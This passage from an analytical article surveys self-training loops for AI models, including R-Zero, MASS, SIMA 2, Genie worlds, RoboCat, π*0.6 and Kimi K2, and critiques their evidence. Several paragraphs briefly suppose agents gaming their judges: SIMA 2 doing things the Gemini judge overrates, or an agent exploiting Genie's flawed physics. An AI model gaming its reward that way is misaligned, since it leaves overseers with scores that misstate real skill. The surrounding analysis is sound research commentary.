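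R-Zero's labels also worsened because the Challenger's reward keeps the Solver's answers divided. This kept the success rate near one half instead of letting it fall to 2%. Each round's votes come from the Solver before it trains on them, so the accuracy of its single answers can be compared with that of the majority answer.

| Round | Single answers correct | Majority answers correct | Factor by which voting improved the odds |
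|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 79% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 69% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 45% | 63% | 2.1 |

Voting was only about half as effective after the first round. It corrects mistakes that appear in a few of the Solver's answers, but not mistakes that most of them share. The Challenger gets the same reward for a question that leads the Solver into a shared mistake as for one that is just difficult. The generation-verification gap is shrinking again, and here the model also chooses the questions.

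Bad labels are an obvious possible cause of the decline in scores, but the evidence is inconclusive. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving slightly in round 3, when more than a third of its training answers were wrong, and its scores didn't drop until round 4. A loss of variety could have contributed, given how much the model depended on the penalty for repetition.

### Questions drawn from documents and code

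Later systems tried to draw questions from material outside the model. In *SPICE* (2025), the Challenger writes its tasks from a large collection of documents. This addresses two weaknesses of closed self-play. A model that invents both question and answer can make up facts, and two copies of one model contain the same information, so neither can learn much from the other. If the Challenger takes a question and its answer from a document that the solver hasn't seen, the reference answer no longer depends on the solver's own output. *SPICE* reports better results than self-play without documents, with gains in both mathematics and general reasoning.

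*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment for the same purpose. One model writes questions that take varying numbers of search steps to answer, and another learns to find the answers. As the second model improves, the first receives less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards writing questions that take more search steps.

Code repositories are an even better source, because software can be run. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives agents real repositories in isolated environments, where they create bugs and then learn to fix them. The method needs the source code and the software it depends on, but no human-written bug reports or tests. Because the agent starts from working code, the original version is good evidence that a repair exists. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems, the paper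 reports steady improvement during training and better results than methods that use human data. These benchmarks test much the same bug-fixing skill that the agents practiced, so the results are not evidence of transfer to unrelated tasks.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reintroduces some human data. Its Challenger gets between zero and five example questions each time it writes a new one. The examples keep it from drifting, and sometimes giving it none leaves it free to explore. The Solver then trains on questions it is moderately uncertain about.

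These changes weaken the claim that the methods need no data, since people wrote the documents, repositories and examples. They could still ease the data shortage, because one document or repository can support many tasks. *LongZero* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that task-writing has also spread to agents and games. SIMA 2 practises on generated tasks in virtual worlds.

### MASS: a model that judges its own research

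For many useful tasks, neither a program nor a document can supply the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with small research projects, such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices and writing a report. The method, MASS, comes from the company Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley. It uses one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the projects, judge them and decide how to do them better.

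The model starts each cycle by searching for a good way to organise the work. For every project, it writes a workflow that divides the job among several copies of itself and specifies the order in which they run and what each must return. It then carries out the project, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the workflow based on its own criticism.

The model then runs the best workflow for each project 18 times, ranks the results in a tournament it judges itself, and trains on the top 15 trajectories. The researchers remove the workflow from the main agent's training prompt so the model learns to organise its work this way without instructions. The first cycle used 119 trajectories from eight projects.

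GPT-5.5, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote all twelve projects, including three that the researchers reserved for testing. MASS therefore tests self-judgement rather than self-written tasks, and does so with some help from a better model.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles and had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the models' work on the three test projects. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons. They preferred the second-cycle model to the original in 69.9%, and to the first-cycle model in 60.8%. Since 50% would mean no difference, the second cycle gained more than the first, as a compounding loop requires, but three projects are a very small sample. On ScienceAgentBench, a public set of 102 data-analysis tasks from science, the score rose from 28.8% to 30.4% after the first cycle and to 31.7% after the second.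 The gains of 1.6 and 1.3 points are about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

The model's judgement improved along with its work, the opposite of what happened in R-Zero. Its verdicts agreed with those of the two outside models 73% of the time at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it had never trained on judging. One possible reason for the difference from R-Zero is that the MASS projects came from a fixed set, while R-Zero's Challenger kept searching for questions that the Solver answered inconsistently. But agreement with stronger models doesn't prove the verdicts are right. If all three models rate well-organised reports more highly, agreement could rise without the research getting sounder. The win rates have the same weakness because they come from the same two judges.

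Judgement may not have been the main constraint. Using GPT-5.5 in place of the weaker model sped up the search for good workflows less when it only judged them than when it also wrote them. The weaker model did eventually find workflows that clearly beat its ordinary way of working on 11 of the 12 projects.

The clearest change was in how often the model delegated work. Without any workflow in its prompt, the original model successfully delegated part of the job in 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. This habit seems to have helped on other research tasks. The model's score on MLR-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning projects, rose from 1.58 to 2.40, and across four research benchmarks it scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output. It did not improve on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests practical command-line work. It scored 37.3% there before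 training, 35.3% after the first cycle and 35.2% after the second.

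## SIMA 2: an agent that trains itself in virtual worlds

SIMA 2 is an agent that plays video games. It sees only the screen, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "Gather the berries". Google DeepMind built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is less capable than larger Gemini models but fast enough to play in real time.

In a three-dimensional game, an attempt at a task is recorded as video, and often no program can tell whether it succeeded. SIMA 2's self-training therefore relies on other Gemini models to set the tasks and judge the attempts. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), claims that the agent can learn new games without further human data, and that its experience can then train a more capable version of the agent. This is close to the bootstrapping argument.

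### The human data behind the first version

Before SIMA 2 generated any data for itself, it went through two stages of training that depended heavily on people (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025).

The first stage was fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of paid participants playing games. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions and the other carrying them out, so that every instruction came before the action it caused. The recordings contained no reasoning, so the researchers distilled it from the stronger Gemini Pro by having that model add thoughts and dialogue to a small number of good examples.

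The second stage was RL on tasks that a program could check. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction and a function that verified success. Participants suggested most of the tasks, and the researchers removed any that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, where it succeeded about twice as often as its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Among Gemini models that had not trained on any gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the same kinds of task and Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. So SIMA 2 gained nearly all the skill it brought to self-training in the two earlier stages.

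The 3.2% figure doesn't quite prove that the loop needed people to get started. If Flash-Lite had a 3.2% chance on every task, 32 attempts at each would produce at least one success on about 65% of them, which is plenty to train on. More probably, it succeeded at a few easy tasks and never at most of the others, so a loop would have had nothing to learn from on those. The paper doesn't include a run that starts from untrained Gemini, so it doesn't show whether the loop could have started without people.

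### Gemini as task setter and judge

The self-training cycle has three steps.

1. **Set a task.** A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. **Score the attempt.** A second Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
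3. **Train.** The scored attempts go into a bank of experience, and the next version of SIMA 2 trains on it.

The task setter can also receive the agent's recent scores, which lets it assign more practice on weak skills.

The SIMA Team calls the judge a universal reward function, meaning one that can score any task. The paper's other scoring methods are more limited. In a research environment, a program can read the internal state to check whether the agent really lifted a cube, but commercial games rarely allow this. For those games, the researchers wrote programs that read messages on the screen, which only works for events that trigger a message. Human raters can judge almost anything, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree, so the researchers collected five ratings per video. The Gemini judge needs only the video and the instruction. If such a judge is reliable, the data loop could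 extend to nearly any activity that a camera can record, including many that nobody could write a program to check.

There is little evidence that the judge is reliable. Using a small dataset, the researchers adjusted its prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed in the end.

Pairwise preferences also can't establish what score should count as a success. If the judge added ten points to every score, each pair would stay in the same order and the judge would agree with people just as often, but an attempt that used to score 45 would now count as a success. The calibration is therefore better evidence that later attempts improved on earlier ones than that they succeeded.

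### Learning an unfamiliar game

The main test was ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. The researchers had kept it out of all earlier training. It had been in early release only since June 2024, so it was a new setting for Gemini as well.

The first experiment used fixed tasks, so it didn't need the task setter. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in a shelter, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop's menu. At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of them. Its scores rose steadily over successive rounds until it passed 50 on every task. Its average eventually exceeded that of people with several hours or more of experience in ASKA. It had learned to recognise objects such as the rain collector and to put out a campfire.

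The paper doesn't state how many rounds there were or whether each used the same amount of play and computing power, so it gives no basis for calculating a gain ratio.

The scores may also misrepresent how SIMA 2 compares with people. The same Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the scores could rise partly because SIMA 2 learned to do things that the judge overrates. The researchers had already written programs that detect success in ASKA from on-screen text, which could have provided an independent check, but they report the self-trained agent's results only as Gemini scores. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, so a person who wanders around before picking the berries could score lower than an agent that walks straight to them, even though both completed the task.

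The second experiment used the whole cycle. The researchers prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games, and the task setter gave it extra practice until it could use the menu.

To test the result, people gave the agent instructions for advancing through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of items a player must make to unlock others. The self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence than the scores from the fixed tasks, because an agent can't advance in ASKA by looking successful to a judge. However, the test covers only one game, and because people gave the instructions, it tests only whether SIMA 2 can carry out someone else's plan.

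The researchers tested people who played video games but had never played ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of 25 tasks. The researchers had to use first attempts because the players picked up the game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. By comparison, SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of practice and retraining.

### Practice in generated worlds

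A studio had to build each game that SIMA 2 trained on, and Google DeepMind had to license it. A world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to a player's actions, could supply environments much more cheaply. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe Genie 3, a world model that turns a text prompt into a world that a user can explore in real time at 24 frames per second. Genie 3 generates each frame from the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's actions, without an underlying map or game engine. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that such models make it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

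The SIMA Team tried this on a small scale. They split a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. The tasks mostly involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. After self-training in the urban worlds, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also beat the original agent on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. The Gemini judge scored the tasks here too.

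This is real transfer between environments, but only of one skill. Walking towards a visible object works the same way in a forest as on a shopping street. ASKA was harder for SIMA 2 because it had different rules, including a new crafting system. Generated worlds currently vary enormously in scenery but much less in what an agent can do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses, along with text that is often illegible unless it was part of the prompt. With both limitations, an agent could hardly learn to use a crafting menu in such a world.

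The worlds are also short-lived. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that they stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, which covers a Google talk from 2026, reports that scenes break down after around a minute. By comparison, SIMA 2 took up to an hour to build the shelter in ASKA. Google DeepMind released a successor, Genie 4, in a research preview on 27 October 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the earlier limit, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*.

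Computing power is another constraint. For an hour of practice at 24 frames per second, a large model has to generate 86,400 frames. Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026) reports that when Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026, it limited each session to 60 seconds because of the computing power required. Generated worlds would replace a shortage of environments with a demand for more compute. That may suit a company with plenty of chips, but it makes the loop's contribution harder to separate from the effect of extra compute.

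The more basic objection is that a generated world may not behave like the real one. According to TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. For example, objects in Genie worlds can change or vanish when the player looks away, so an agent searching for a mushroom might learn to keep turning round until one appears.

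Generated worlds also weaken one of the defences against model collapse, which is that an agent's trajectories include observations from outside the model. In a Genie world, one model sets the task, another generates the observations and a third scores the result. If all three are wrong in the same way about how water flows, nothing in the data will correct the error. An agent may still learn a lot from Genie, which has learned things about how scenes change that SIMA 2 hasn't. But it is then learning from another model, much as in distillation, and its knowledge of the physical world can't become more accurate than Genie's without observations from another source.

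This matters most for robots. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) describes the hope that unlimited simulated worlds could make up for the lack of real-world data and let agents discover new strategies, as AlphaGo did in Go. The Genie 3 experiment is a first step, but the agent acted only in simulation.

### Which model got better?

The cycle improved SIMA 2 but not the Gemini models that set the tasks and judged the attempts. A separate judge doesn't change when the agent does, which is an advantage over R-Zero, where the model's own votes became less reliable as its questions got harder. But the agent can only learn distinctions that the judge can make. Once the judge gives full marks to both a good attempt and a slightly better one, further training can't steer the agent toward the better one.

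Google DeepMind could, and probably would, replace the judge with a newer Gemini. In terms of the gain ratio, the newer model would be a better teacher from outside the loop, unless SIMA 2's data had helped to train it. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports using the data to train Gemini. The experience bank trains the next version of the agent, which is a specialist, while the bootstrapping argument requires a loop that includes the foundation model.

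The SIMA Team also tested how gameplay training affected the model's other abilities. The table gives the change in score after each of the two early stages, as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

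These changes are relative, not in percentage points. If the original model had answered 60% of the GPQA questions correctly, a fall of 19.5% would leave it at about 48%. RL reversed some of the loss in mathematics but added to the losses in programming and science.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes the weights that a model relied on for its old skills, and key presses and mouse movements are very different from the text Gemini had learned from. The SIMA Team tried to prevent it by mixing some of Gemini's pretraining data with the gameplay, and found the mixture crucial for keeping the original abilities. They describe the remaining losses as minor. That seems an understatement for a fall of almost a fifth, although they cite other work in which training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

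SIMA 2 is far better at games than the Gemini model it started from, but worse at mathematics, science and programming. It is therefore not more general by Jiang's strict test, which requires a model to improve at something without getting worse at anything else. The table only covers SIMA 2 before self-training, so it is unknown whether practising in ASKA or Genie worlds weakened its other abilities further.

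The SIMA experiments don't test whether adding gameplay to the pretraining data would harm or help the next Gemini. Fine-tuning an existing model on gameplay is much riskier for its old skills than including the same recordings as a small part of a huge pretraining dataset, because in pretraining the model learns everything else at the same time. Gameplay might even help there, for instance with understanding space or the consequences of actions.

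The SIMA Team does describe a way to combine the two kinds of ability without retraining the general model. In one set-up, Gemini Pro periodically watches the recent video and sends instructions to SIMA 2, which carries them out. Together they built a campfire in a game by following a diagram. The team says that better versions of Gemini will immediately improve this combination. But Gemini Pro's weights stay the same throughout, so it learns nothing lasting from what SIMA 2 does.

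### SIMA and Gemini in 2026

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have released a successor to SIMA 2 by late 2026. Its *Genie 4* page lists, as a future application, worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills. The page also describes an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon, the company's general model, planned a task and Genie 4 simulated the steps. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's recent pace. He was referring to AI systems that help develop new models, and the article doesn't mention data from games.

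The company's most prominent game result of the year used a different method. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft by killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon, in a little over 27 hours without human input. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they played by writing 2,783 short programs. A software library carried out the movements and reported the positions of blocks and creatures as text, so the agents never had to interpret the screen. They died 605 times, worked out what had gone wrong, and wrote rules to avoid repeating their mistakes.

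The interface explains part of the difference between this result and the 7.0% that an untrained Gemini Pro scored in SIMA 2's training games, so the advance in general models is smaller than the comparison suggests. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". The Minecraft agents didn't have to play that way. Still, they kept to a plan across thousands of dependent steps, and the SIMA Team had listed such long tasks among SIMA 2's weaknesses.

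The agents also learned without changing the model, by keeping lessons in shared notes and 42 reusable functions that helped them for the rest of the run. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes them passing on tips and warnings through the game's chat. Neither account mentions training on the recordings, though a run like this produces more than a day of trajectories with a clear outcome.

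## RoboCat and π*0.6: robots retrained on their own attempts

A robot has to collect its experience in real time. Nobody can run a thousand copies of it, and someone or something has to put the objects back after each attempt. But its observations come from the physical world, whereas SIMA 2's practice in Genie worlds relied on another model's predictions.

Google DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) was an early, very explicit version of the data loop under these conditions, and it ended with a new general robot model. π*0.6, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, learned more from each attempt but used the results to train specialist models.

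### RoboCat's single round

RoboCat is a transformer that controls robot arms. Its instruction is a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, and its output is a series of arm movements. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, describe one round of the loop:

1. People operate an arm remotely to demonstrate a new task 100 to 1,000 times.
2. The researchers fine-tune the current model on the demonstrations, which produces a specialist in that task.
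3. The specialist practises on real robots, usually for thousands of attempts.
4. The researchers add the demonstrations and the practice to the full training set and train a new general model on all of it.

The specialist may forget older tasks, but the next general model learns old and new tasks together.

RoboCat learns only by imitation, but it can use failed attempts. If a robot tries to put an apple in a bowl and leaves it beside the bowl, the researchers label the attempt with its own last image as the goal, which makes it a correct example of putting an apple beside a bowl. They also pair successful attempts with final images from other successes at the same task. To find the successes, they trained classifiers that were right about 90% of the time. On a task with a 10% success rate, half of the attempts those classifiers accept could be failures.

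For many tasks, the robot reset the scene by performing a different task. After one policy (a trained controller) put a gear on a peg, another could take it off, so the robot kept working without a person and both attempts produced useful records. For the stacking blocks, a script moved the pieces to new positions.

The round covered 11 tasks. Robots made 112,295 practice attempts, and about a third succeeded. People had demonstrated the same tasks 31,819 times and succeeded 68% of the time. The robots supplied 3.5 times as many attempts but only 1.7 times as many successes. Their practice took at most about 1,260 robot hours, assuming every attempt ran to its time limit. People spent more than 4,000 hours on demonstrations, but those hours included additional tasks.

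In a small experiment to isolate the effect of practice data, Bousmalis and colleagues trained two models with 364 million parameters on the same older tasks and the same 500 demonstrations from four new ones. One model also trained on the robots' own attempts at the new tasks, and it did better on all four. The experiment didn't test whether an equal number of extra demonstrations would have helped as much.

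The full-size model makes the two harder to separate, as the figures for six of the tasks show.

| Task | Successful human demonstrations | Practice attempts | Success in practice | Success of the new general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a potato | 2,553 | 9,870 | 28% | 67% |
| Lift a carrot | 2,819 | 9,633 | 33% | 50% |
| Build an inverted pyramid | 1,409 | 12,236 | 9% | 17% |
| Lift an apple | 1,956 | 14,175 | 57% | 40% |
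| Stack blue on green | 424 | 8,012 | 52% | 45% |
| Build a tower | 926 | 12,494 | 38% | 23% |

The new model clearly beat its data collectors on some tasks and fell short of them on others. Classifiers probably scored the collectors' practice attempts, while people scored the new model, so small differences mean little. For the potato task, the collectors had trained on at most 1,000 demonstrations, while the new model's training set had over 2,500, plus 3.8 million attempts from simulation, mostly by other agents. We can't tell how much of the rise from 28% to 67% came from each source.

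Adding all this data made the model more general. It outperformed an earlier, narrower version on the tasks that version was trained on, and it more easily learned to put fruit in a bowl. Skills also carried over between robots, though the model needed demonstrations on the new one. The earlier version could do nothing with an unfamiliar arm that had a three-fingered hand. After 1,000 demonstrations on that arm, the new model lifted a gear in 86% of attempts, close to the 88% that human operators managed.

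RoboCat ran one round, so it has no gain ratio.

### Recap: telling good actions from bad ones

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains a particular weakness of imitation in robots. A small slip puts the robot in a situation its demonstrators never got into, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. Training the robot to copy its own attempts doesn't help if it also copies the slips.

The method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use to address this is called Recap. It starts from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model builds on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and its pretraining included tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The researchers fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, then repeat these steps:

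1. **Collect attempts.** The robot works on its own, though on most tasks a person sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. **Train a value function.** This separate network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. **Label the actions.** A program checks whether each action brought success closer than the value function had predicted.
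4. **Retrain the policy.** The model trains on good and bad actions alike, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input. In use, it always receives the positive label.

If V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, the advantage of an action is

A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50.

Suppose the estimate falls from 3,000 steps to 2,900 over those 50 steps. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so A is 50. If it fumbles and the estimate rises to 3,020, A is −70. A can therefore show which action caused a failure, even when the failure comes later. A robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle may not fail until it tries to insert the holder, but with a good value function, the estimate rises as soon as the robot makes the bad grip.

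The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they lowered that share to about 10%. They always labelled human corrections as positive.

Asking for a positive action changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive).

An action that the robot takes 10% of the time should rise to 20% under the new policy if it earns a positive label in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for all actions. An action that the robot never takes stays at zero. This is the coverage problem from the section on ReST-EM. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Recap explores new solutions only through randomness and human corrections. Like ReST-EM, Recap restarts from the pretrained model in every round to avoid drift.

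### Practice compared with demonstrations alone

The main comparison is between the final model and the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Practice more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. The company also claims in its announcement that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. That doesn't fit the paper's figures, because a model that ends above 90% after halving its failures must have started at about 80% or higher.

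The robots had a good deal of human help in making these gains. Of the 843 espresso attempts in the practice data, 429 included corrections. The T-shirt and shorts task is a cleaner test because the robots practised it without corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly increased speed. Over both rounds, successes per hour rose by 50%.

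Progress was less steady in assembling cardboard boxes, where the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second. Each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The second round trained on the attempts from both rounds, so part of its gain may come from having twice as much data. Because there were only two rounds and the data grew between them, neither task provides a reliable gain ratio.

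Another experiment tested whether retraining could eliminate one error, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time under a strict standard. The main text attributes this result to RL alone, without corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment.

Recap's use of bad actions seems to matter. Amin and colleagues trained another model on the same T-shirt data with a method that gives weak actions little or no weight. That model succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the one trained with Recap.

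The trained robots could work for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

### How many attempts fit into a day?

The time limit for each task gives a rough estimate of how fast one robot can practise. The calculations below assume that every attempt uses the full time limit and that resets take no time.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts per robot in 24 hours | Attempts collected | Robot hours |
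|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 432 | 600 over two rounds | 33 |
| Espresso | 200 seconds | 432 | 843 in one round | 47 |
| Varied laundry | 500 seconds | 173 | 737 in total | 102 |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 144 | 1,920 over two rounds | 320 |

RoboCat's shorter tasks allowed more attempts a day, from 720 for building a pyramid in two minutes to 4,320 for a 20-second lift. ReST-EM generated 240,000 solutions to mathematics problems in one round. A box-folding robot running nonstop would need more than four and a half years to make that many attempts.

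A coding agent may also spend ten minutes on an attempt, but a developer with enough computing power can run 1,000 copies at once, or 144,000 attempts a day. Restarting each environment restores it exactly. Matching that rate with robots would take 1,000 robots, and their surroundings would have to be reset physically, for example by refilling the coffee grinder.

The physical loop partly makes up for this by needing few attempts at each task. All the practice in the table comes to about 500 robot hours, which is tiny compared with the demonstrations used in pretraining. Practising a wide variety of tasks, which the bootstrapping argument depends on, would take much longer. Suppose a developer wanted one round of practice on 7,500 tasks, the number of mathematics problems that ReST-EM used, with 300 attempts at each. At 200 seconds per attempt, this would take 125,000 robot hours, or about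 14 years for one robot. A hundred robots running nonstop could finish in under two months, but people would also have to reset and label 2.25 million attempts, which would take nearly 19,000 hours at half a minute each.

Recap relied on people for labels, resets and corrections, and Amin and colleagues say their system is not fully autonomous. RoboCat shows how to automate some of this labour, but with a less accurate verifier. Robots also need repairs. Amin and colleagues thank technicians for maintenance but don't report how often anything broke, so the full cost of an attempt is unknown.

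### Does fleet data improve a general robot model?

Recap's practice produced a separate specialist for each task, starting each time from the same pretrained robot model, which was not updated. The bootstrapping argument depends on a shared model that improves from all the robots' experience, and in 2026 researchers began testing this on robot fleets.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on the experience of 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. The eight tasks included restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea, and the longest took three to five minutes. The robots sent their attempts, along with occasional human corrections, to a central learner. The learner combined this new data with older data and regularly sent back an improved policy while the robots kept working.

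Robots in different places produce very uneven results, so the method estimates a range of outcomes for each action instead of an average. If an action leads to success only one time in ten, its average is low, and a policy trained on that average might drop the action. The range still includes the rare success, so training can make it more common.

After practice that typically lasted a few hours, the shared policy averaged 95% success, and the longest tasks improved most. This is stronger evidence for the bootstrapping argument than eight single-task models would be, because one model got better at several tasks at once. But the average covers only tasks the fleet practised. A more general model should also improve at tasks no robot in the fleet has tried.

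*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of 96 robots, which could make almost 14,000 ten-minute attempts a day. Its method starts from an older Physical Intelligence model and improves it without new demonstrations or corrections. Operators still reset the scenes and label the outcomes. Robots working on the same task share a policy, so the design mainly tests whether a fleet can learn one task faster.

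A commercial test comes closer to changing the foundation model itself. Physical Intelligence added data from Weave, a company that makes laundry-folding robots, to the pretraining of its general robot model. It fine-tuned versions pretrained with and without the Weave data for laundry. The added data reduced missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in. Adding data from working robots to pretraining can evidently improve a model, at least for the work those robots do. Whether this counts as bootstrapping depends on who controlled Weave's robots. If people operated them remotely, the gain came from more human demonstrations.

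## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2: foundation models trained on agents' tool use

Most of the loops so far produced specialists, such as a theorem prover or a robot that folds laundry. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are general language models that were trained partly on records of agents using software tools. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released them in July and December 2025, respectively, and anyone can download the weights. Newer models have overtaken both, but the reports on them explain in some detail how such records can become training data for a general model, as the bootstrapping argument requires.

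Human-written text contains few records of this kind, so both companies used language models to create many of the tasks and some of the tools.

### Kimi K2: simulated tools and simulated users

K2 has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot added the tool-use trajectories later, during fine-tuning. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot made them.

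1. **Collect tools.** Moonshot took more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. It also generated over 20,000 synthetic tools, by dividing broad fields such as financial trading into narrower applications and designing tools for each.
2. **Create agents and tasks.** Different instructions and combinations of tools gave thousands of distinct agents. Every task came with a rubric that set out what counted as success and how the agent should be using its tools along the way.
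3. **Run the tasks.** A language model played the user, with its own personality and way of talking. A simulator played the tools. It kept track of the effects of earlier actions and sometimes returned a partial failure.
4. **Judge the attempts.** Another language model compared each trajectory with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

This is rejection sampling, as in ReST-EM, but with a language model in place of the answer key. It produced tens of thousands of training examples.

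Simulation makes it easy to vary the tasks, since an agent can practise trading, for example, without a real brokerage account. But it has the same weakness as the generated worlds in which SIMA 2 practised. If a simulated calendar wrongly rejects overlapping appointments, K2 will learn that real calendars reject them too. Moonshot acknowledges this limit, and for software tasks it ran real code and used tests to judge the results.

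Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning on moderately difficult tasks with checkable answers. For work such as creative writing, K2 acted as the judge, comparing pairs of its own answers. Moonshot kept retraining the judge on the checkable tasks so that its judgement would improve along with the model's writing. That could slow the closing of the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues found, if skill at judging mathematics carries over to judging prose. The report attributes broad improvements to the method but doesn't measure its effect separately.

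K2 did well on tests of tool use. In τ²-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. K2 scored 70.6, 56.5 and 65.8 on the three parts, compared with 69.1, 39.0 and 32.5 for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-0324. Moonshot states that the synthetic trajectories improved tool use significantly, but without scores for a version of K2 trained without them, we can't separate their effect from that of pretraining or RL. K2 also scored 76.5 on ACEBench, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because Moonshot took ideas for its pipeline from ACEBench's method of generating data.

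### DeepSeek-V3.2: tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but the prompts cover four kinds of work. The 1,827 environments that DeepSeek built from scratch contain only 4,417 of them, or about 2.4 per environment, rather than the nearly 50 that the introduction's totals suggest.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
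|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | extracted from existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | synthetic | written by models |

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, concludes from the reports on K2, V3.2 and similar models that synthetic data is the core of RL for agents. For V3.2, models wrote 64% of the prompts, but 95% of the tasks used real tools.

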